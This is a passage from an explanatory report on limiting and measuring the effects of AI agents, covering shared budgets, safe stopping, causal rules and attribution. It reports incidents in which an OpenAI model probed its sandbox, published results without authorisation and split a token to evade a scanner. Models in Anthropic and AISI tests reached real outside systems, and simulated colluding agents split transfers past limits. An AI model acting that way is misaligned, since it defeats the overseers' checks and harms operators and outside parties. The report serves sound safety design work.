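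Mohammadi, who also worked on Atomix, proposes a shared account for residual losses. Each action receives a charge, set high enough that the residual loss should stay below it 95% of the time. In the simulation, the company recovers 75% of a purchase's value on average, but the charge is 52% of the value to allow for bad outcomes. A $15,000 order therefore costs $7,800 of the budget, although the average loss is only $3,750. The system works as follows:

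1. A pricing service outside the agent works out the charge from the tool's specification. The agent cannot set its own price.
2. The software checks the budgets of the agent, its workflow and the whole company. To each one, it adds the new charge to those already committed or reserved.
3. If any total would exceed its budget, the software denies the action or sends it to a human. Otherwise it reserves the charge in all three accounts at once.
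4. When the action becomes final, the software turns the reservation into a committed charge. If someone cancels the action, the software releases the reservation.

Reserving the charge in advance prevents two agents from spending the same money. Suppose $10,000 of the budget is left and two agents each propose an order with a charge of $7,800. If both checked the balance before either order was complete, both orders would pass. Reserving the first order's charge leaves $2,200, so the second order doesn't pass.

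Mohammadi compared this system with separate checks on each order. The results are averages over 300 simulated runs, shown as multiples of the company's $250,000 limit.

| Number of agents | Exposure with single-action checks | Exposure with the shared budget |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.4 | About 0.48 |
| 200 | 9.7 | About 0.48 |
| 1,000 | 48 | About 0.48 |

With 50 agents, the group exceeded the limit in all 300 runs under single-action checks, but never under the shared budget. With 10 agents, the single-action checks were safe. The budget's 0.48 follows from the cautious charge, because 32 orders of $15,000 fill the account but their average combined loss is only $120,000.

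Total exposure reached 48 times the company's limit partly because the limit stayed at $250,000 while the number of agents, and the exposure with it, grew 20-fold. If the company had raised its limit in proportion, exposure would still have been 2.4 times the limit. More importantly, the single-action checks worked as designed but did not keep total exposure within the limit.

The budget also stops an attacker from evading a limit by splitting one large transfer into many small ones. In the simulation, colluding agents split a transfer to move the full $1.5 million past the single-action checks. The shared budget let through $459,000 however finely they split it, because the deduction from the budget depends on the amount transferred, not the number of calls.

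Copies of an agent can cause the same problem. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes an agent that may spend 100 units and creates two modified successors. If each inherits the original limit, they can spend 200 between them. The paper's system divides the remaining allowance among the successors, and returning to an older version of the agent does not restore money already spent.

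### Why reacting to losses is too late

Instead of pricing every action in advance, a circuit breaker stops the whole fleet as soon as the observed loss reaches the limit. In Mohammadi's test, the final loss was 1.03 times the limit when the breaker had instant information about losses, and 2.2 times the limit when that information arrived 50 time steps late. The rush of orders lasted exactly 50 steps, so the delayed breaker did almost as badly as single-action checks alone.

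A circuit breaker triggered by losses acts only after the irreversible action has happened, so an earlier warning sign would give it more time. Shavit and colleagues compare automatic shutdowns to the circuit breakers on stock markets, and suggest triggers such as a sudden influx of jobs from unknown accounts. A fleet of purchasing agents could similarly pause when many of them propose the same order within minutes. This would also interrupt some legitimate rushes of orders, and nobody has tested how often.

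### Blocked work and wrong prices

The shared budget limits losses by blocking orders. When the budget equalled the company's limit, it allowed all the routine orders before the price jump, but only 14% of orders during the rush. The budget was then exhausted, so even routine purchases had to wait until it reset. A budget half that size still allowed 93% of routine orders. A budget of twice the limit allowed more of the rush orders, but losses exceeded the limit in up to 33% of runs.

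One misbehaving workflow could also use up the account and block the others, cutting their throughput to 48%. Limiting that workflow to 60% of the account's total raised the others' throughput to 89%. Another remedy is to let a human approve a limited number of additional orders. Fifty approvals per period restored post-rush activity to 93% of normal and added $75,000 of exposure.

Mohammadi records these approved orders in a separate account and counts a run as exceeding the limit only if the unapproved loss is too large. Like auto mode, this distinguishes losses that someone accepted from losses that nobody authorised. But the approval still has to cover the consequences, as the misses in auto mode showed.

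The system depends on correct charges. Setting every charge at half its proper level caused excessive losses in 32% of runs, even though the account appeared to be within budget. Setting charges at four times the proper level let only 5% of the proposed value go ahead. Operators will notice blocked work quickly, so it is safer to set charges too high than too low.

Prices that are accurate on ordinary days can also be too low in a crisis. In one test, the event that caused the rush also reduced the average recovery from 75% to 25% of an order's value. The average loss rose to 75% of the value, but the account still charged 52%, and losses exceeded the limit in 59% of runs. Raising the prices during the rush helped only if the system detected the change almost immediately. A delay of 5 time steps left the failure rate at 39%, and a delay of 10 steps was no better than having no detector. Losses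 exceeded the limit even more often, in 77% of runs, when colluding agents got final transfers falsely labelled as refundable.

The agents in this simulation followed simple probabilities, and Mohammadi chose the size of the rush. Mohammadi also examined 38,452 recorded benchmark runs to test whether real agents act together like this. On average, a single planted instruction in AgentDojo produced the same external effect in 84% of the runs that encountered it. That supports the idea that shared information can push many agents into the same mistake. It doesn't show how often this happens in companies, because the benchmark's designers planted the instructions to test this weakness.

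### OpenAI's pause of a long-running model

A budget can't detect an agent that reaches an unauthorised result through ordinary steps that use little of the budget. OpenAI had this problem with an internal model designed to work on its own for very long periods. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 20 July 2026) explains why the company paused internal access to the model and how it restored access.

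In one case, OpenAI told the model to post its results from a programming contest only to Slack, the company's chat service. The contest's instructions asked participants to submit on GitHub, a public website for sharing code. The model spent an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to block outside access, and then published the results on GitHub without authorisation. OpenAI quickly closed the submission but could not undo the disclosure, because other participants had already seen the method, and six later record entries cited it.

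In another case, a security scanner blocked the model because its code contained an access token. The model split the token into two disguised pieces that the program rejoined when it ran. A check on either piece alone would have found nothing wrong. The model wrote explicitly that the purpose was to avoid the scanner.

After these incidents, OpenAI paused internal use of the model and built new tests from the failures. It trained the model to remember instructions during long runs, since its models had become worse at this as runs got longer. It also gave users a better view of what the agent was doing, and added a monitor that reviews the whole run and can pause the session and alert the user. The user can then inspect the work and let the agent continue if it was a false alarm.

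OpenAI tested the monitor by repeating a few of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. It reports that the new safeguards caught considerably more unwanted actions, and that all the ones they missed were low-severity. The company then restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious attempts to get around the safeguards.

This account supports checking whole runs, but it gives no catch rate, false-alarm rate or number of runs. The model also did not always attempt the same action when OpenAI repeated a situation, so some of the improvement could be chance. One miss seems to have been low in severity only by luck. The model issued a command to kill every process it had permission to stop on that machine, but the command timed out before it ran. A rating based on what the command would have done would have been higher.

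### When stopping does harm

A monitor that pauses a session mid-task can also leave things worse than before. Shavit and colleagues describe an agent that is arranging a meeting for five people and stops after sending two invitations, which leaves two people expecting a meeting that may never happen.

Some plans are safe only if the agent completes them. For example, an agent may turn off a server's security alerts during maintenance, intending to turn them on again. A comparison of the server before and after the completed plan will show no change, but if someone halts the agent halfway, the server is left without security alerts.

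The order of the steps can make a plan safer to interrupt. Suppose an agent has to transfer 1,000 booking records to a new database, and no new bookings arrive in the meantime.

| Point at which the agent stops | Transfers each record and deletes the original immediately | Copies everything, switches to the new database, then deletes the originals |
|---|---|---|
| Halfway through the copying | 500 bookings are missing from the database in use | The old database is complete and still in use |
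| Halfway through deleting the originals | Does not apply, because each deletion follows its copy | The new database is complete and in use |

Both plans have the same final result, so checking only the outcome would not distinguish them. An operator who may need to halt the agent should prefer the second plan, even though it needs more storage.

Stopping an agent also does not stop work it has already sent elsewhere. In the log-file example, the queued email to customers may go out after someone halts the agent. A deletion with a 48-hour delay, such as Railway's, will still happen unless someone cancels it. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) gives a similar example from share trading. The system approves and queues an order, then reduces the agent's trading limit. If the program that submits orders treats the approval as final, it will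 carry out a trade that is no longer permitted.

Shajari's solution is to give each state of the agent's authority a version number. The approval in the example carries version 41, and reducing the limit creates version 42. Just before the trade, a gate compares the two numbers and rejects the old approval. Shajari tested this only with a simulated broker. The method can't help when an outside service runs the queue and doesn't check the version.

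### A safe stopping state

A safe stopping state is one in which the agent can stay off for a stated time without causing further loss or unauthorised effects. This requires that:

- no call has an unknown result
- no queued job will run without a valid approval
- no temporary change leaves a system exposed
- a person has a record of what the agent finished and what remains.

The stated time matters because whether a pause is safe can depend on how long it lasts. If an agent has reserved a hotel room and the reservation expires in 24 hours, stopping the agent overnight is safe but stopping it for a week is not.

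An agent cannot always be in a state where it is safe to interrupt, but it can prepare for an interruption before leaving one. Shavit and colleagues suggest that the agent set up a fallback, such as a script that tells the two people already invited that the meeting may not take place. The script has to run separately because the agent will be off and, if it was halted for misbehaving, should not be in charge of the cleanup.

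When shutting down an agent, it is better to block new actions, freeze the queue and run the fallback before revoking the agent's credentials, because the fallback may need them to cancel a booking or restore the security alerts. If the agent is actively leaking data, however, the operator may have to revoke the credentials at once and accept the unfinished work.

Shavit and colleagues add that the original user should be able to stop any agents that their agent has started, and that no agent should be able to interfere with its own shutdown. They recognise that stopping can be the worse choice, for example when a faulty agent is still helping in a life-threatening emergency. They also warn that a complicated task may need a fallback that is itself an agent, which raises the question of how to stop that agent.

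Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, the people who oversee an AI system that the Act classifies as high-risk must be able to interrupt it, for example with a stop button, so that it halts "in a safe state". They must also be able to override or reverse its output, and to remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. These duties apply as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026. The *National Law Review*, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), reports that the amendment postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Article 14 does not define a safe state. A machine may be safe once it stops moving, but an agent may have queued payments and half-transferred records, so the provider will have to work out which states are safe before anyone presses the stop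 button.

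## Measuring consequences in open environments

A provider can work out which states are safe only if it can tell what the system will do next. It can do this in a closed environment such as a simulator, where software can read the whole state, only the agent changes it, and nothing more happens once the agent stops. In an open environment, other people and systems also act, much of the state can't be read, and effects continue after the agent stops. In the log-file example, the email to customers makes the environment open, because no file on the staging server shows what customers do after reading it. The server looks closed if we count only files.

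### What an action leaves unchanged and what follows from it

Researchers who described actions in formal logic met part of this difficulty long before agents had software tools. To predict the result of an action, a program needs a description of what the action changes and what it leaves alone. The difficulty of stating what stays the same is called the frame problem. In a classic example, a program tries to prove that a person can phone someone by looking up the number and dialling it. The proof fails without a statement that the person still has a telephone after looking up the number. A designer could add a statement for every fact that each action leaves alone, but m facts and n actions may need m × n statements. An agent with 50 commands, on a server described by 10,000 facts, might need 500,000 statements.

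The usual solution is to list only what an action changes and assume that everything else stays the same. But the listed changes can cause others. Handling these indirect effects is the ramification problem, which *The Ramification Problem in the Event Calculus* describes as the frame problem for actions with indirect effects. *Ramification and Causality* (Thielscher, 1997) gives the example of a switch whose only listed effect is to turn off a light. Someone in the dark room then runs into a chair, the chair falls into a television, and the television implodes and sets off the fire alarm.

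General rules about the world can supply the missing effects, but only if they specify what causes what. In Thielscher's simplest circuit, a bulb is on exactly when switches 1 and 2 are both closed. Suppose switch 1 is open and switch 2 is closed, so the bulb is off. When somebody closes switch 1, a program can make the rule true again by turning on the bulb or by opening switch 2, and the rule doesn't determine which. Thielscher therefore uses causal rules, such as "closing switch 1 turns on the bulb if switch 2 is closed", and applies them one at a time until the state is consistent. *A Causal Theory of Ramifications and Qualifications* also argues for replacing constraints on states with causal laws. Causal rules are also more compact than a full list of effects. If ten such circuits share a switch, a full list for toggling it needs 2,048 entries, but two causal rules per circuit are enough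 to cover the bulbs.

One such causal rule is that customers receive an email when a configuration file disappears. A gate that lacks this rule makes the same prediction for removing the file as for a harmless action, so a gate in an open environment should distinguish "no effect" from "no known rule".

### State that nobody can read

Some of the unreadable state is in other organisations' systems, and an agent's recovery tools can make it harder to find. Suppose an agent saves a checkpoint, books a hotel room and then returns to the checkpoint. The hotel still holds the booking, but the agent has lost the booking number. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) calls such a booking an orphaned effect, because nobody can confirm or cancel it without the lost record. The researchers found no general mechanism that ties every kind of outside effect to an agent's checkpoints.

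The best available remedy is a settlement receipt, which is confirmation from the system where the effect took place. *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents* (2026) describes a gate that records an effect as complete only if the effect has a verified receipt. If the receipt is missing, the result is "Indeterminate". *When AI Agents Commit* (2026) proves that every completed effect has exactly one receipt if a database writes both in a single transaction, which either finishes completely or changes nothing. A company can set this up in its own database, but if its agent books a hotel room, the hotel would have to provide it.

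A detailed receipt could also reveal a tool that does more than its calls request, which would break Zhang and Zhang's guarantee.

### Disclosure

Even complete records would not make a disclosure reversible. Suppose an agent asks for help on a public forum and includes a log containing a database password and 500 customers' addresses. Deleting the post ten minutes later returns the forum to its earlier state, but a reader may have kept a copy, and the principal cannot undo what the reader learned. A counter might show that 30 people opened the page, but not how many copied it.

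Deleting a post that discloses private information only prevents new people from reading it, so undoing the disclosure depends on whether the principal can make the information useless. The principal can do this for a password by changing it, but can't change where customers live.

Capping the payout doesn't limit the harm either. *Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (2026) describes a way to compensate customers for damage by an agent, but it excludes public disclosure, whatever maximum payout the contract states.

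A remedy has to work before the agent releases the data. In Fokou's design, data that the agent reads carries a sensitivity label, and the label follows the data through later tool calls. A check can then block a message that contains the password, even if the agent is allowed to read the file and send messages. Choosing a label for text that the model writes is difficult. If everything it writes after opening the file inherits the label, the agent can hardly send anything, but if only exact copies inherit it, a paraphrase will get through.

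### Delayed effects and the choice of horizon

Every measure of consequences has a horizon, the time after which it stops counting them. If an agent changes a setting so that new backups expire after 30 days instead of a year, the change looks harmless with a one-week horizon, because all the new backups stay in place for the first 30 days and only then start to disappear.

A longer horizon catches the loss but makes its cause harder to identify. If colleagues make 200 changes a day, a check after 31 days has to separate the agent's effects from those of about 6,200 other changes. Naiff and Goel note that, over a long enough period, even lifting a finger can change who is born, so a measure should count only effects that somebody could have predicted to some extent.

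An operator can choose a separate horizon for each process. For the backup setting, it would be at least 31 days, and the result should be "unknown" until then, as with the mail queue. For predictions made before an action, Thielscher's informal rule is that one step should include everything that happens until somebody has a chance to intervene, for instance by catching the falling chair. If somebody will review the backup settings on day 20, the gate can leave the later loss to that review. But it has to predict an email that leaves within seconds, before anybody can intervene.

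Effects can also arrive after the operator thinks the agent's authority has ended. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (2026) tests this by withdrawing an agent's permissions when the notice does not reach every part of the system. In 18 of 20 such runs, agents made a total of 344 further calls, all of which reached outside servers. They changed files or database records 145 times. An operator should therefore keep counting effects until every component has confirmed the withdrawal. The researchers created the notification fault deliberately, so these figures don't measure how often it happens.

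### Effects that depend on other people's decisions

A retailer's agent emails a supplier that next month's order may be smaller, and the supplier cancels a shift of temporary workers. The email is the agent's only action and the only change in the retailer's records, but the workers lost a day's pay, perhaps because of the email. Another supplier might have phoned first to ask whether the news was certain.

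If we judge the email by its result, the same message can be harmless or costly depending on the supplier. Suppose one supplier in ten would cancel a shift, at a cost of $20,000. The expected loss is $2,000, although the actual loss is either $20,000 or nothing. Before the email is sent, the agent and the gate have only the estimate.

A cautious gate can rate a message when the agent sends it, which is the last point the agent controls, as if the recipient will act on it. This works for requests to pay, delete or publish something, but it works badly for an agent whose job is to give advice, because every suggestion would be rated as if someone had followed it. A gate that does not rate messages would miss what the agent brings about through other people. Naiff and Goel point out that an agent with limited power of its own could persuade a human to act for it.

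### Small effects that accumulate

Effects that are each too small to justify asking a human can add up. If a gate allows any action that increases a server's load by less than 1%, and 200 agents each add 0.5% of the original load, the load doubles without a warning.

Changes can also break a rule together without adding up to a larger quantity. Zhu and Wang describe two permitted changes that together violate a requirement to keep two things separate. For example, a company may require different people to approve a supplier and to pay it. If one agent makes Kim the approver and another makes Kim the payer, Kim holds both jobs and the rule is broken, even though each change is allowed while someone else holds the other job.

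The remedy is to check the combined state just before each change takes effect, and to keep a running total for shared resources, as the shared budget does for losses. Checking whole plans in advance is harder because their steps can interleave in many orders, 184,756 for two plans of 10 steps each. Zhu and Wang's checker examines the permitted orders, but returns "Indeterminate" if the work exceeds its resources. All of these checks need someone to name the resource or write the rule first.

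### What would have happened without the agent

Changes by other people create a more basic problem of attribution. An agent rewrites a company's booking page, and cancellations rise from 40 to 55 a day. In the same week, a competitor cuts its prices. The effect of the agent's change is

effect = Y₁ − Y₀,

where Y₁ is the number of cancellations with the new page and Y₀ is the number there would have been with the old one. The company can observe that Y₁ is 55, but it can never observe Y₀ for the same week. If Y₀ is 40, the agent caused 15 extra cancellations a day. If the competitor alone would have raised the number to 52, the agent caused 3. Choosing an inaction baseline, which avoids the interference problem, tells the company which Y₀ it needs but not how to find it.

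Logs are enough to measure an effect when it is direct and the system records who caused it. For example, a file server's log can show that the agent deleted 42 files. The email to customers will probably appear under the mail server's own account, so connecting it to the agent requires the causal rule as well as the log. A log also can't show whether a colleague would have deleted the same files an hour later.

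If software can restore the environment, it can run the comparison. *ReplayRCA* (2026) does this for failed agent runs in a deterministic environment, where the same action in the same state always has the same result. The software repeats every recorded action up to the step in question and confirms that each response matches the original byte for byte. It then tries a different action and lets the agent continue.

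The comparison needs a placebo, in which the software restores the same state and repeats the original action, because the model may behave differently the second time. Suppose the original run lost data, as do 30% of placebo runs and 5% of runs with the new action. Changing the action then reduced the risk by 25 percentage points. Comparing the new runs with the original run alone would put the reduction at 95 points. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) uses a different control, in which the same model makes the decision again. This shows how much the outcome varies when the software changes nothing else.

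Both methods depend on returning to the same state, which researchers do not always check. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) discusses an earlier experiment that tried to recreate 590 states by repeating recorded steps. The experiment confirmed that the instructions for recreating each state were the same, but not that they led to the same state. Some states also cannot be fully restored, because a snapshot of a company's server, for example, does not include its customers. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) names hidden state, irreversible operations and changing outside services as limits on such comparisons.

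A full repeat of a run can also be hard to interpret. According to *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026), clean comparisons are rarely possible in realistic settings because each run follows its own sequence of states and decisions. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) describes a narrower test that keeps the earlier steps fixed, changes what the model sees and compares only its next decision. This test can help explain why the agent chose an action, but it does not show what the action did to the world.

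When an agent repeats an action often, the operator can compare similar cases instead. The company could show the new booking page to a random half of its visitors. The competitor's prices would affect both halves, so the difference in cancellations would estimate the effect of the page. The result is an average, so it helps little in judging a single deletion, and the test exposes half the visitors to any harm the page causes.

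A causal model can estimate the missing outcome when no comparison is possible. *HANSARD* (2026), a design for investigating failures in groups of agents, replays a recorded run with agent X suppressed. It defines the agent's effect as

v(X) = P(harm) − P(harm without X),

where each P is a probability over the replays. If two agents each order the deletion of the same volume, suppressing one of them doesn't save it. Both agents then have an effect of 0, although the volume would have survived without them. *HANSARD* therefore also compares the run with one in which the whole group is absent, and warns against treating the difference as harm that belongs to particular agents.

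The replay takes its tool responses from the recording, so it can't show how an outside service would have answered a call that was never made. *MACIE* (2025) describes a learned model that simulates how other agents and the environment would respond. But *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) notes that in its own model, the agent can be represented by the actual language model, while the environment is only approximated. In an open environment, the approximation has to cover customers and competitors. For the booking page, a range of 3 to 15 extra cancellations would be more credible than either number alone.

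### When an agent is optimised against the measure

The errors described so far are independent of what the agent is trying to do. That changes when developers train an agent to score well on a measure, or let it search for the plan with the lowest score. Suppose three plans complete a task equally well, and the measure counts only some of their harmful effects.

| Plan | Harm counted | Harm not counted | Total harm |
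|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 0 | 9 | 9 |

An agent that finds only plans A and B chooses B, so the measure reduces harm. A more capable agent also finds C and chooses it because it has the best score, but C does the most damage, so the same measure becomes harmful. This can happen without the agent intending to evade the measure, because it only has to choose the plan that scores best.

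An agent can cause harm that goes unmeasured if the harm occurs after the time horizon, comes about through somebody else's decision, or is split into pieces below the threshold. Naiff and Goel add that an agent that calculates its own impact has an incentive to change its picture of the world so that its actions look minor.

Operators can reduce this risk by calculating the measure outside the agent and keeping some checks out of its training. If the training score improves while results on the separate checks get worse, the agent's effects have probably moved to where the measure doesn't count them. But if developers retrain the agent until it passes those checks too, the checks become part of the training target and developers need new ones.

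### Two boundaries that did not hold

An effect boundary can be wrong before anybody optimises against it. In July 2026, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of cybersecurity tests. The models were told they had no internet access, but some test machines were connected. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six runs, models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April, and the two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact had not noticed them. In one incident, a model published a package that was public for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems.

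The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported another case in August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) points out that AISI, unlike Anthropic, had given the agents internet access on purpose. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions on the internet in 10 of 122 runs. General security monitoring detected the activity after it had begun, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that by 1 October the institute had tightened internet controls, introduced real-time monitoring and could resume most evaluations.

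In both cases, the declared effect boundary enclosed a test, but the real boundary was wider, so counting only the effects inside the test would have missed those outside it. Operators therefore have to check the boundary as well, by trying to reach an outside address before a run and recording outgoing traffic during the run.

### What each remedy leaves unmeasured

| Remedy | How it helps | What it leaves unmeasured |
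|---|---|---|
| Narrow boundary | The agent can reach only systems that an inspector can read | Unknown connections, and what people do with the agent's results |
| Staging | The agent tries the action on a copy first | Responses from real people and outside services |
| Pessimistic default | The gate treats an unknown effect as unauthorised and irreversible | How likely or serious the effect is |
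| Settlement receipt | The system that carried out an action confirms the result | Effects that system does not record, and later consequences |
| Delayed release | People have time to check or cancel | Consequences that start only after release |

A narrow boundary is the best starting point because it leaves fewer effects to measure. It also limits the work the agent can do. For example, an agent that handles customers' bookings has to be able to reach the customers. Testing the agent in a staging copy of the system can reveal a missing causal rule, such as the one that sends the email, but only if the copy includes the mail system and has no connection to real customers.

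A receipt's reliability depends on its source. *Bonded Recourse* accepts a receipt as objective evidence if the service provider signed it or somebody can check it independently. A statement from the agent's operator goes to review instead. *Beyond Memory* (2026) warns that software may sign a receipt before the storage transaction fails, so even a validly signed receipt should state which stage the action had reached.

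Delayed release gives people time to review a change but no information about its effects. With the backup setting, the loss began after 30 days, so a 48-hour wait would have helped only if somebody had used it to read the setting and understand it.

Pessimistic defaults are the only one of these remedies that still applies when nobody can predict or observe an effect. They also restrict the agent the most when used widely, because almost every action in an open environment has some unknown effect, and applying them to all of those effects would stop the agent from acting. They are most useful for disclosures and for messages that ask people to do something permanent, since testing on a copy of the system can't show how readers will respond and a receipt confirms only that the message arrived.
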